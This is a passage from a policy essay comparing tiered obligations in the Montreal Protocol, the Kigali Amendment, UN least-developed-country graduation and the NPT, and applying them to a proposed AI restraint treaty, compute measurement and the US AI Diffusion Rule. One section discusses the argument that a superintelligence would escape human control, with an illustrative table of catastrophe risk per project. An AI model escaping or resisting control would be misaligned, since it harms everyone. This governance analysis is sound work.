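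| Out of Article 5 | Slovenia (2000), Malta (2004), Cyprus (2005), Romania (2007), Croatia (2013) |

All five countries that left Article 5 status were members of the European Union or preparing to join it, which is also why Malta and Cyprus joined Annex I. None left because its income had crossed a threshold. The parties were more flexible than the climate negotiators about letting countries move into the developing-country group, and Turkey, which never got out of Annex I, has Article 5 status.

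### Why the test never caught China

China joined in 1991 with about 1.15 billion people, so it could consume roughly 345,000 weighted tonnes a year and stay below 0.3 kg per head. Exports did not count towards its total, so a country of that size could become a very large producer without coming near the threshold.

After 1999 the threshold no longer determined any country's classification. It was based on consumption of CFCs and halons, which the phase-out has nearly ended, so even the United States would fall below it today. A threshold based on one technology can stop distinguishing between countries once they give up that technology.

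China nevertheless had to meet the end dates. A Chinese vice minister, quoted in Xinhua's *China overfulfills ozone-depleting substance cut targets as climate efforts intensify* (2026), said the country had phased out about 720,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, more than half of the developing countries' total. In 2019, however, scientists traced a large share of new emissions of one banned CFC to eastern China. Producing that gas by then breached a binding duty, so other governments could press China to stop without first arguing about which tier it belonged in.

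### Kigali's later schedules

Manufacturers replaced many of the old chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, in Kigali, the parties agreed to cut HFCs too. They kept the Article 5 list and divided it in two. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reported during the talks that China would lead one group while other major HFC consumers joined the second.

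The limits below are percentages of each country's own baseline.

| | Most developed countries | Article 5, group 1 | Article 5, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limit | 90% from 2019 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Limit in 2030 | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Limit in 2040 | 15% | 50% | 80% |
| Final limit | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Group 1 contains China, Brazil and most other developing countries. Group 2 has ten members: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Russia and four other former Soviet republics, which count as developed, also got easier first steps.

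Group 2 looks like a concession made to reach an agreement, since no consistent test of wealth or climate would produce these groups. Its members could point to their heat and their growing demand for air conditioning, but Niger and Chad are also very hot and much poorer than the Emirates, and they had to freeze their consumption four years earlier. The parties also created a separate exemption for very hot countries, and nine of group 2's ten members qualify for it.

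Almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The decline in Article 5 countries began that year, before group 1's freeze took effect. Some of the fall may be an accounting effect, because group 1's baseline depends on its consumption in 2020 to 2022, which gave countries a reason to use more in those years.

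### The American demand to reclassify China

The United States Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. It attached a declaration that China "is not a developing country". As a condition of approval, it also required the Secretary of State to propose, before the protocol's 35th meeting, deleting China from the 1989 list, according to the Congressional Record (2022). Senators had added both provisions by 96 votes to none, reports the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that opposed the amendment. The Byrd-Hagel resolution of 1997 passed by almost the same margin.

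Senator Mike Lee, who co-sponsored the addition, objected to China's extra ten years and to its eligibility for a fund to which the United States contributes the most. His office set out the case in *The Kigali Amendment Places America at a Competitive Disadvantage*. John Thompson, a State Department official, had told senators that the status gave China no real competitive advantage because newer American substitutes would soon make HFCs obsolete. The Competitive Enterprise Institute replied that China would hardly fight so hard for something worthless. That is a fair point, but China also had to consider the climate talks, where the same status matters far more.

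The proposal reached the parties in Nairobi on 23 October 2023. China asked them to delete it from the agenda. According to UNEP, the Chinese delegate argued that the country concerned had initiated every earlier change of status, that the proposal violated state sovereignty, and that developed countries bore the main historical responsibility for damaging the ozone layer. The American delegate answered that the parties had changed classifications before, and that China now had the world's second-largest economy and was the largest producer and consumer of the controlled substances.

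Both delegates had a reasonable argument about precedent. The 1993 decision shows that parties had once sorted countries by data, but nobody had previously nominated another country for promotion.

*MOP 35 Highlights* (Kantai, Nyingi and colleagues, 2023) reported that Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau insisted on self-nomination and that Kuwait wanted indicators beyond economic growth. On procedural grounds, Australia and Canada supported keeping the item on the agenda. One delegate warned that many other developing countries would face removal later, a fear of precedent that also arose in the climate talks. The parties left the item on the agenda in square brackets, pending informal consultations, and did not discuss it again in plenary.

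European governments did not unite behind the American proposal either. *Montreal Protocol* (2023), an archived chain of internal emails, shows that the Czech Republic was ready to co-sponsor it and Poland wanted to extend it to other countries. German officials thought it had little chance of success and was probably meant to satisfy the Senate. They also asked why it singled out China when Chile, Uruguay, Saudi Arabia and Singapore had kept Article 5 status after leaving the OECD's list of aid recipients.

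A Swedish official calculated that reclassification would have required China to end its use of HCFCs, an intermediate generation of refrigerants, from 1 January 2025, instead of cutting it by 67.5 per cent. China's HFC limit would also have dropped at once from the full baseline to 60 per cent of it. Few governments would accept such a change at just over a year's notice, so a rule for moving countries between groups also needs a transition period.

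Finnish and Polish officials suggested separating the two benefits of the lower tier, so that a richer country would lose its funding but keep its schedule. According to a French official, a similar arrangement already exists: Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have agreed, without a formal decision, not to request money from the fund. This leaves more money for poorer countries and avoids a vote, but it depends on continued goodwill.

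### What a stale category costs

The senators were probably right that China no longer belonged in the same group as Burundi. But misclassifying a country does limited harm, because countries in the lower tier also have binding duties and the schedules converge. Suppose a country that should be in the developed group stays in Kigali's group 1 with the same baseline. From 2024 to 2044, the slower schedule lets it use more HFCs than the faster one would, and the extra totals about ten times its annual baseline. From 2045, the extra is 5 per cent of the baseline a year. For CFCs, the difference between the two schedules fell to zero in 2010.

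The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, set no date by which countries outside Annex I would have to accept limits. They could have come under limits only by being reclassified, which made arguments about the lists more bitter.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also tighten the lower tier's duties without moving anyone out of it. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group is enough to adjust the schedules for chemicals already controlled. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, with no right to opt out like the one in the climate convention. In 2007 the parties moved the developing countries' end date for HCFCs from 2040 to 2030. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment that each country must ratify.

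The protocol's success does not prove that its tiers would have worked for carbon dioxide. A few companies made CFCs, they found substitutes fairly quickly, and the protocol restricts trade with countries that don't join. Fossil fuels had no comparable replacement in 1992. India would probably have rejected a ten-year delay followed by a cap on coal.

Countries' HFC limits also converge only partly under Kigali. Each country keeps a percentage of its own baseline, so a country that used a lot of HFCs in the baseline years will permanently have a larger allowance.

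The developed countries' side of the bargain is not entirely secure either. In 2023 Russia and four other former Soviet republics said that contributions to the Multilateral Fund were voluntary, and the parties deleted a paragraph about arrears, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023). The fund's expert panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The parties approved a replenishment of $695 million in November 2026, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The shortfall may be smaller than it looks, since nearly half of the previous three-year budget came from money already due to the fund and from interest.

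A delay with an end date must also be survivable for the world, which is more likely with refrigerants than with the most dangerous AI systems.

### Leaving the list of least developed countries

The United Nations keeps a list of least developed countries, which qualify for trade preferences and extra aid. Unlike the climate lists, this list has published criteria. The Committee for Development Policy, a group of independent experts, reviews countries against those criteria every three years. The thresholds from its 2024 review apply until the next review in 2027.

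| Criterion | To join the list | To leave it |
|---|---|---|
| National income per head, three-year average | $1,088 or less | $1,306 or more |
| Human assets index (health and education) | 60 or below | 66 or above |
| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below |

A country must meet all three criteria to join the list. To leave, it normally has to meet two of them at two successive reviews, although an income of $3,918 or more is enough by itself. The gap between the entry and exit thresholds stops a country from moving on and off the list after one bad harvest. If the committee recommends graduation and the UN's Economic and Social Council endorses it, the country usually has three years to prepare.

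Bhutan met the income and human assets criteria in 2015 and again in 2018, but not the third criterion, vulnerability. The General Assembly gave it five years to prepare, and it left the UN's list of least developed countries on 13 December 2023. Some benefits continue after a country leaves the list. The European Union, for instance, extends duty-free access for another three years.

A country must consent to joining the UN's list of least developed countries, but it can be removed without its consent. Governments can often obtain a delay, as when the General Assembly moved the Solomon Islands' graduation from 2024 to 2027. Graduation is also slow, and only eight countries had left the list by the end of 2024, though it dates from 1971. Still, those eight left through a known procedure, and no other country had to argue that they had become too rich to stay. They were losing support rather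 than accepting limits on their industries, so the procedure has never been used for a change as difficult as moving South Korea into Annex I.

### The nuclear cut-off of 1 January 1967

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also has a measurable test, but its cutoff date had passed before the treaty existed. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members must give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. No other country can ever meet the definition, so it works as a named list even though it is worded as a threshold.

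There was a good reason to close the nuclear treaty's upper tier to new countries. Countries in that tier may keep their weapons, so an open threshold would have rewarded every new country that exploded a bomb. The climate convention instead places the burdens on its upper tier, so closing that list rewarded the countries that stayed outside.

Nuclear capability spread despite the fixed date. India tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998. Neither has joined the treaty, nor has Israel, which most governments believe has nuclear weapons. Any of the three would have to disarm to join. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty therefore has no tier for the newer nuclear powers while they keep their weapons, and its inspectors have the least access in those countries.

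Changing the definition would require an amendment, which any of the five could block. In Article VI, they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, which would make the two tiers' duties converge. But the treaty set no schedule for keeping that promise, and the parties added none when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

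## Which duties could differ in an AI agreement

The nuclear treaty has survived even though four countries built bombs outside it, and the phase-out of CFCs succeeded even though China had fourteen more years than the United States to finish it. An AI restraint agreement may not be able to tolerate such exceptions. How many it could tolerate depends on how each country's actions add to the danger, which the economist Scott Barrett has studied for other global problems.

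Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) deals with goods that benefit every country, whether or not it helped pay for them. Some, such as slowing climate change, depend on the total effort of all countries. Others depend on the country that does least, and the usual example is eradicating a disease. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter to the climate, whereas polio will disappear only if every country takes part.

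### Whether AI restraint depends on the weakest contributor

Scher and colleagues in effect put AI in the same class as polio when they write that a breakout to superintelligence by "anyone, anywhere" must not happen even once.

1. Alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, is so hard that a superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control.
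2. A single project could build such a system, and the harm would reach every country.
3. An exempt country is therefore a place to build, and its exemption could undo everyone else's restraint.

Large exemptions are costly for the climate too, since the countries outside Annex I have together produced about half of all emissions since 1850.

The claim about alignment is the most disputed. Scher and colleagues say they do not defend it in full. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the longer case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the book's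 argument and finds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much more fully that the danger is real than that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments must adopt one now.

How much risk an exemption adds depends heavily on how hard alignment is. For example, an agreement might stop nine of ten projects that are trying to build superintelligence and exempt the tenth. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that every project has the same chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others.

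| Chance of catastrophe per project | Risk from ten projects | Risk from the exempt project alone | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1% | 90% |
| 10% | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 90% | 10% |

If each AI project has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, AI resembles the climate, because stopping nine-tenths of the projects removes about nine-tenths of the risk. It resembles polio if the chance is 90 per cent, because even one remaining project leaves most of the risk in place. Someone who doubts that any single project would be decisive can therefore accept exemptions that Scher and colleagues cannot. Fraud, cyberattacks and other harms from many weaker systems would probably also add up much as emissions do.

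But this doesn't make exemptions safe at the lower figures. At 10 per cent per project, the agreement removes most of the risk but still leaves a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. The table is also based on only one project operating under the exemption, although others would have a reason to move to exempt countries.

Moving an AI project is easier than moving a steel industry. At the chip speeds and prices that Scher and colleagues use, 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million and could reach the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days. A training run a hundred times larger would take about four months on 10,000 chips, which would cost some $310 million. Buildings and electricity would add to this, but many governments could afford it. The staff would also be small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have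 about 5,000 technical employees, and they report a common belief that only hundreds are critical. These figures show only that a small country could host a prohibited run, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take.

The comparison with polio fails in one respect. A disease usually survives longest in poor or war-torn countries, and richer ones can help by paying for vaccinators. In AI, the weakest contributor may be a rich and powerful country that does not want to stop, and aid would not persuade it to.

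Barrett doubts that treaties suit goods of this kind, which need every country to take part, because any government may decline to join a treaty. Threats of retaliation are also less useful than usual, because a government that believes superintelligence would kill its own citizens cannot credibly threaten to build it. Two countries that share a polluted lake, by contrast, can each credibly threaten to resume polluting if the other does.

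The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues penalises countries that stay outside by denying them AI chips. As a last resort, it permits sabotage or military strikes against any country, member or not, that is trying to build superintelligence. They base this on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that many governments would dispute. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on non-members are a milder model, and Anomaly credits them with solving the free-rider problem.

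### Two arguments for lighter duties

Few countries can build the most advanced AI systems, so exempting the rest seems unlikely to weaken an agreement much. Third World Network cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American models received about 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 per cent. Those figures measure the use of AI systems, but the ability to build them is probably just as concentrated.

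Most countries have little AI capability, which can make exempting them seem low-risk, much as exempting China from emission limits did in 1992. But their low capability is also a reason to include them. A country gives up little by accepting a ban on something it cannot yet do, so its government is more likely to agree now than after its own companies have started to catch up. An exemption could also attract foreign companies, which would bring the capability the country was assumed to lack. Scher and colleagues foresee a firm in one country hiring an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, and they would make all three governments responsible.

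The critics make a stronger case with their other argument, that an equal ban would preserve the lead of the countries already ahead. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the draft's cap allows. Their owners could keep using them, but a country without such a model could never train one. Even a medium-sized run, above 10²² FLOP, would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A country would also need both governments' consent to buy equipment for making AI chips.

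Scher and colleagues could answer that anyone can download many existing models, and that the leading countries would give up the most because they would otherwise advance furthest. They list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan. This only partly answers the complaint, because a halt that lasted for decades would prevent anyone from overtaking the leaders, even as it kept them from pulling further ahead.

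A shared laboratory might be fairer. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe several plans under which only an international institution could train models above a certain size, but they decline to include this exemption in their own proposal. If alignment is very hard, a catastrophe could also start in a shared laboratory, and governments would have to compensate latecomers in some other way.

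### Sorting the duties

A duty can safely vary between countries if the agreement would still work when a country took full advantage of the lighter version. The central prohibition and inspectors' access therefore have to be the same everywhere, but most other duties can vary.

| Duty | Can it differ between countries? |
|---|---|
| Obeying the cap on training | No |
| Obeying limits on research that makes training cheaper | No, because other countries can copy the results |
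| Admitting inspectors | No, though their methods can differ |
| Registering and moving chips | Yes, by weeks or months |
| Reporting | Yes, according to the chips a country has |
| Paying for the system | Yes |
| Giving up existing chips | Yes, above a common minimum |
| Receiving access to permitted AI | Yes |

Barrett's account of SARS shows the danger of gaps in a reporting duty. Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. They had broken no international rule, because the health regulations then in force required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An AI agreement with inspections only in countries that had large data centres when it was signed would have a similar gap, because countries that built them later would not be inspected.

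Inspection methods can still differ between sites. Under Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a military data centre might have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors than a commercial one. Scher and colleagues concede that governments may see this as unfair.

The rule for surprise visits to suspected secret sites is a more serious weakness. These visits need the consensus of the governing council, and the draft does not stop the United States or China from blocking a visit to its own territory. Both could still rely on their own intelligence services, but a third country that suspected one of them could not force an inspection.

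Timing can vary only a little. The gradually converging schedules that worked for refrigerants would be dangerous if they delayed the ban itself, since a country could use the delay to build what the ban prohibits. But a country with few officials could have longer to register its chips and move them to monitored sites, though this would also give someone more time to hide them. The draft gives every country 120 days for this work, and its commentary suggests starting with data centres of more than 100,000 chips in the first ten days and continuing with those above 10,000 in the next thirty.

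The reporting workload would vary between countries even under identical rules. Each country would have to update its register of chip clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A government with no cluster above the cut-off would have almost nothing to report, and its workload would increase automatically as its industry grew.

Council members would pay the regular budget, so most countries would pay nothing at first. This is more generous to them than the climate convention, but it also keeps them out of decisions. Barrett saw the same tension in UN peacekeeping, where the permanent members of the Security Council make the decisions and pay most of the costs. He argued that sharing the costs more widely increases the pressure to change who decides. If Japan or Saudi Arabia were asked to contribute, it would probably want a seat.

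Under the draft, large data centres stay where they are, with inspectors inside. Owners of small clusters may have to move their chips to a larger monitored site. They could still own the chips and would use them remotely, the way customers use cloud computing. That would be a minor nuisance for a company in Texas, but for a country whose only cluster belongs to its national university, the nearest such site might be abroad. Letting that country keep a small monitored facility at the council's expense would cost little and would not weaken any essential part of the agreement.

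### How three drafts treat countries

None of the three main drafts sorts countries into tiers. The oldest appears in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which Scholefield and colleagues credit to both Miotti and Akash Wasil.

| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ | Audits above a threshold still to be set, with power to pause a project | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, prior approval above 10²² |
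| Who adjusts the limit | A yearly conference of all members, and later an agency | National AI safety institutes | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Offer to countries without advanced AI | A promise to work towards sharing the benefits | Benefit-sharing and trade as incentives to join | Access to chips and to AI infrastructure for permitted uses |

Miotti's text gives "each State Party" the same duties, but it leaves much of the enforcement for later. Governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate "in good faith" about letting in independent investigators. The article on sharing benefits is one sentence and specifies no sum, technology or recipient.

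Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow large training runs to continue if auditors found the risk acceptable. It would need the United States and China as members. AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine the models. Few countries have such an institute, so those that do could become an informal upper tier, though Scholefield and colleagues leave global inequality outside the scope of their paper. China has no official institute, but they cite research identifying five Chinese bodies that together do similar work. They also mention a proposal for regional institutes to help countries without their own, which might reduce the imbalance if the regional institutes also had a say in the threshold.

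The unequal powers in the draft by Scher and colleagues are clearest in its amendment rule. Amendments take effect when the council's members agree, and other countries can only make recommendations. The drafters chose this rule so that changes would need the agreement of as few governments as possible. The rule would prevent the kind of deadlock that kept Russia's proposal on the climate agenda for more than fifteen years, but Brazil or Nigeria would have to accept new duties without a vote. Leaving would also be hard, since a departing country must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters.

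A government could reasonably prefer the climate convention's slow procedures to that. A larger council, with seats for other regions, would be easier to defend. But each new member would also have a veto, so a council of ten could become as deadlocked as the climate talks.

### What developing countries and China ask for

Governments at the United Nations are discussing issues such as unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children, which are quite different from a cap on training. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. Those three issues were among the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil-society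 project on digital policy.

Uruguay spoke there for the Group of 77, the developing countries' coalition. The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for training, technology transfer, computing capacity and money (Group of 77, 2026). In April it had also asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend. The financing it seeks is voluntary, which is less than the climate convention requires of Annex II countries.

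The Group accepts that AI should be safe and under human oversight, but says these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support". Like Article 4.7 of the climate convention, this makes countries' efforts conditional on the help they receive. An AI agreement could safely attach such a condition to reporting or domestic legislation, but not to the cap, because a late payment would then release a country from the cap.

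The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of dependence on foreign systems, including some trained on those countries' own data. It also rejects governance by "a handful of large economies alone", a position that would be hard to reconcile with a council of two.

China presents itself as a partner of developing countries on AI, as it does in the climate talks. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel and for more help with building capacity. Jia also said that countries have a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping opened a conference on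 AI governance in Shanghai, which the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Scher and colleagues would instead have China govern AI jointly with the United States. China might accept that role, but it would then be harder for it to claim to speak for other developing countries.

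These statements contain no request for an exemption from a ban, since no government has proposed one. Most of the requests are compatible with a ban. A country can have trained regulators, better data and AI for clinics without exceeding 10²⁴ FLOP. A ban would conflict with the Group's wish for the capacity to "develop" the technology as well as use it, and with its insistence on national policy space.

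Computing capacity is the hardest request to meet safely. A national centre with 1,000 advanced chips for hospitals and universities would be a sensible response to the Group's request, but it could reach the draft's cap in about twelve days. Donors could therefore offer such centres widely only if the recipients accepted the same inspections as the United States and China.

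## Measuring national AI capability

Climate negotiators could look up every country's income and emissions, even if they disagreed about which mattered more. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI capability. If an AI restraint agreement is to require more reporting or larger payments from more capable countries, its drafters have to decide how to measure capability, and the obvious measures rank countries very differently.

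### What a tier could measure

A country's tier could depend on the AI chips installed on its territory, the chips its companies own, the models its developers have trained, its skilled people, or its ability to make chips.

Most proposals measure a country's AI capability by counting chips or the calculations they perform. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for this. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. A supplier can withhold hardware, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. Inspectors can measure computing power. A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

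National AI capability is still difficult to measure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that existing rules rely on figures that companies report themselves. Tamper-proof counters inside the chips might solve this problem, but by one estimate they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. Inspectors can already measure a data centre's electricity use, and infrared images can reveal an undeclared site by its heat, but power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation.

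Counting data centres is easier but gives a much worse measure of AI capability. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, cites two totals for American data centres, about 5,400 and 4,438. The source of the lower total lists roughly 500 each in Germany and the United Kingdom and only 369 in China, so tiers based on it would rank China below both. Private investment in AI is also misleading. In 2025 it was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, although Scher and colleagues treat the two countries as the main centres of frontier development.

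A country's AI capability depends heavily on skilled people. Sastry and colleagues note that the researchers who invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and computing power as earlier researchers. But if only a few hundred people are critical, as many in the industry believe, a country's capability could change when they change employers, and inspectors cannot secure people the way they can secure equipment.

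The ability to make chips changes slowly, and the factories are hard to hide. Ranking countries by this ability would put Taiwan and the Netherlands near the top, though neither is a centre of frontier training, and would leave out a country that had bought all its chips. The measure is a sensible way to decide who must help control the chip supply, but it is a poor guide to where a dangerous model might appear.

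### Four hard cases

Suppose an American company runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The chips are on Emirati territory but belong to the American company, and the people using them may be elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that controls exports of advanced chips, recognised in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that one party may own the building while others own the chips, guard them or use them. Territory seems the right test for inspection, because inspectors need the host country's permission to enter and the host could seize the chips. It would be odd, though, to use the same test for sharing costs and bill the Emirates for an American company's computers.

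A country can also rent computing power abroad. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, uses industry projections in which ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027, almost a fifth of the country's projected total. Counting chips by territory would credit all of this capacity to Malaysia, and counting them by owner would also miss ByteDance because it only leases the capacity.

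To catch this, a regulator has to look at the customer, as the United States began to do in November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to foreign companies of a certain kind. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. A customer might still divide its work among unconnected providers, which Ansari considers a weakness of any check that each provider carries out alone.

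A state that downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained internal numbers are public, gains a capability without buying chips or training anything, and none of the five measures would change. This omission could be acceptable up to a point in an agreement that limits only new training, although a developer could continue training the downloaded model from where its makers stopped. An agreement that also limits the use of models would have to account for downloaded ones.

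The last case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose training the stronger model took 10²⁶ FLOP and training the new one takes 5 × 10²³. The new model is within the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, but it has acquired some of the stronger model's ability, and only testing the finished model would show how much.

The table shows which country each measure would credit with the added capability.

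| Measure | American data centre in the Gulf | Computing rented abroad | Downloaded model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on territory | Gulf state | Host | None | Host of the chips, but too little |
| Chips owned | United States | Chip owner's country | None | Chip owner's country, but too little |
| Models trained | Developer's country | Renter | None | Developer's country, in full if testers examine the model |
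| Skilled people or chip-making | None | None | None | None |

No single measure handles all of these cases, but a treaty could base reporting on the chips in each country's territory, with a record of who rents them, and base payments on chip ownership or national income.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has already tried sorting countries into tiers for AI. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control exports of advanced chips. The rule was one government's export policy, but other governments' reactions to it give some idea of how they would receive tiers in a treaty.

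| Group | Members | Chips they could import |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members | No limit |
| Tier 2 | Every country not in the other groups, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen | The equivalent of about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027 |
| Tier 3 | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Almost none |

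The middle group's cap had several exceptions. According to The White House (2025), a government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its cap to 100,000 chips. Companies that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years outside their country's allowance. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish analysts Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) wondered what would stop someone from setting up fictitious companies to place many small orders.

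Whether chips counted against a country's allowance also depended on how the buyer was authorised. If a company bought chips for a Gulf data centre under an ordinary licence, BIS subtracted them from the host country's allowance, but it did not do so if the company had special authorisation. The host's official total could therefore stay the same while the computing power on its territory grew.

Like the climate convention, the Diffusion Rule named the members of some groups and put all other countries in a default group. But its tiers sorted countries by trust instead of capability. The White House described the top group as places with strong protection for technology and interests aligned with America's. Switzerland therefore had the same cap as Yemen, though only Switzerland had much prospect of filling it. Countries wanted to be in the top tier because, as in the nuclear treaty, it carried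 privileges instead of burdens.

The cap was meant to limit capability, but it was a weak tool. CSIS interpreted the aim as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues use, 50,000 H100s working together could perform that many calculations in about 24 days, or seven weeks at half the speed. The rule therefore depended on the chips being spread among many owners or on the frontier advancing quickly.

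### Complaints from the middle group and the rule's withdrawal

Euronews (2025) and Brookings, an American think tank, counted between 120 and 150 members in the middle group. Seventeen of the 27 EU countries were in it. Poland had only about 5,000 advanced chips at the time, a tenth of the cap, so Wójtowicz and Zaręba expected little immediate harm. They objected more to the unclear criteria and to the division of the EU's common market. According to the trade publication Evertiq, EU commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that EU countries posed no security risk to the United States and offered it an economic opportunity.

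The American chip industry's association also complained that the rule "inexplicably" left more than 20 NATO allies out of the top tier, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported, though the official list left out 19. The association predicted that the caps would push customers towards non-American suppliers, even inferior ones.

CSIS thought the greater danger was that middle-tier countries would slowly drift away from American technology, either by building a modest alternative together or by turning to open models, where China was prominent. It accepted that few of these countries had ever been serious contenders in AI, but forbidding a country to compete is quite different from telling it that it was never going to win.

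On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the diplomatic damage from "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status". It also cites the burden on American companies, so the complaints from abroad may not have been decisive.

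Removing the rule from the regulations took much longer. In March 2026 the Commerce Department dropped a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. That rule was still legally in effect, as the law firm Pillsbury told exporters. BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026.

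Besides looking at who rents computing power, the November regulation requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying users with American headquarters. A Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur may therefore need a licence for chips that a qualifying American competitor there can import without one. The United States has given up the three tiers, but it still treats countries unequally, and a company's nationality now matters as well as its location.

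### Four types of country in the Global South

Cai and Guan sort developing countries differently. In their July 2026 study, they assess capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skilled people, and the ability to regulate. They also assess what they call orientation, a government's priorities for AI, which they infer from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and international partnerships. They combine capability and orientation to identify four main types of country.

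| Type | Capability | What the government mainly seeks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium | Growth and better public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Rule-balancing | Medium | Flexibility, through regional coordination and non-binding rules | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia |
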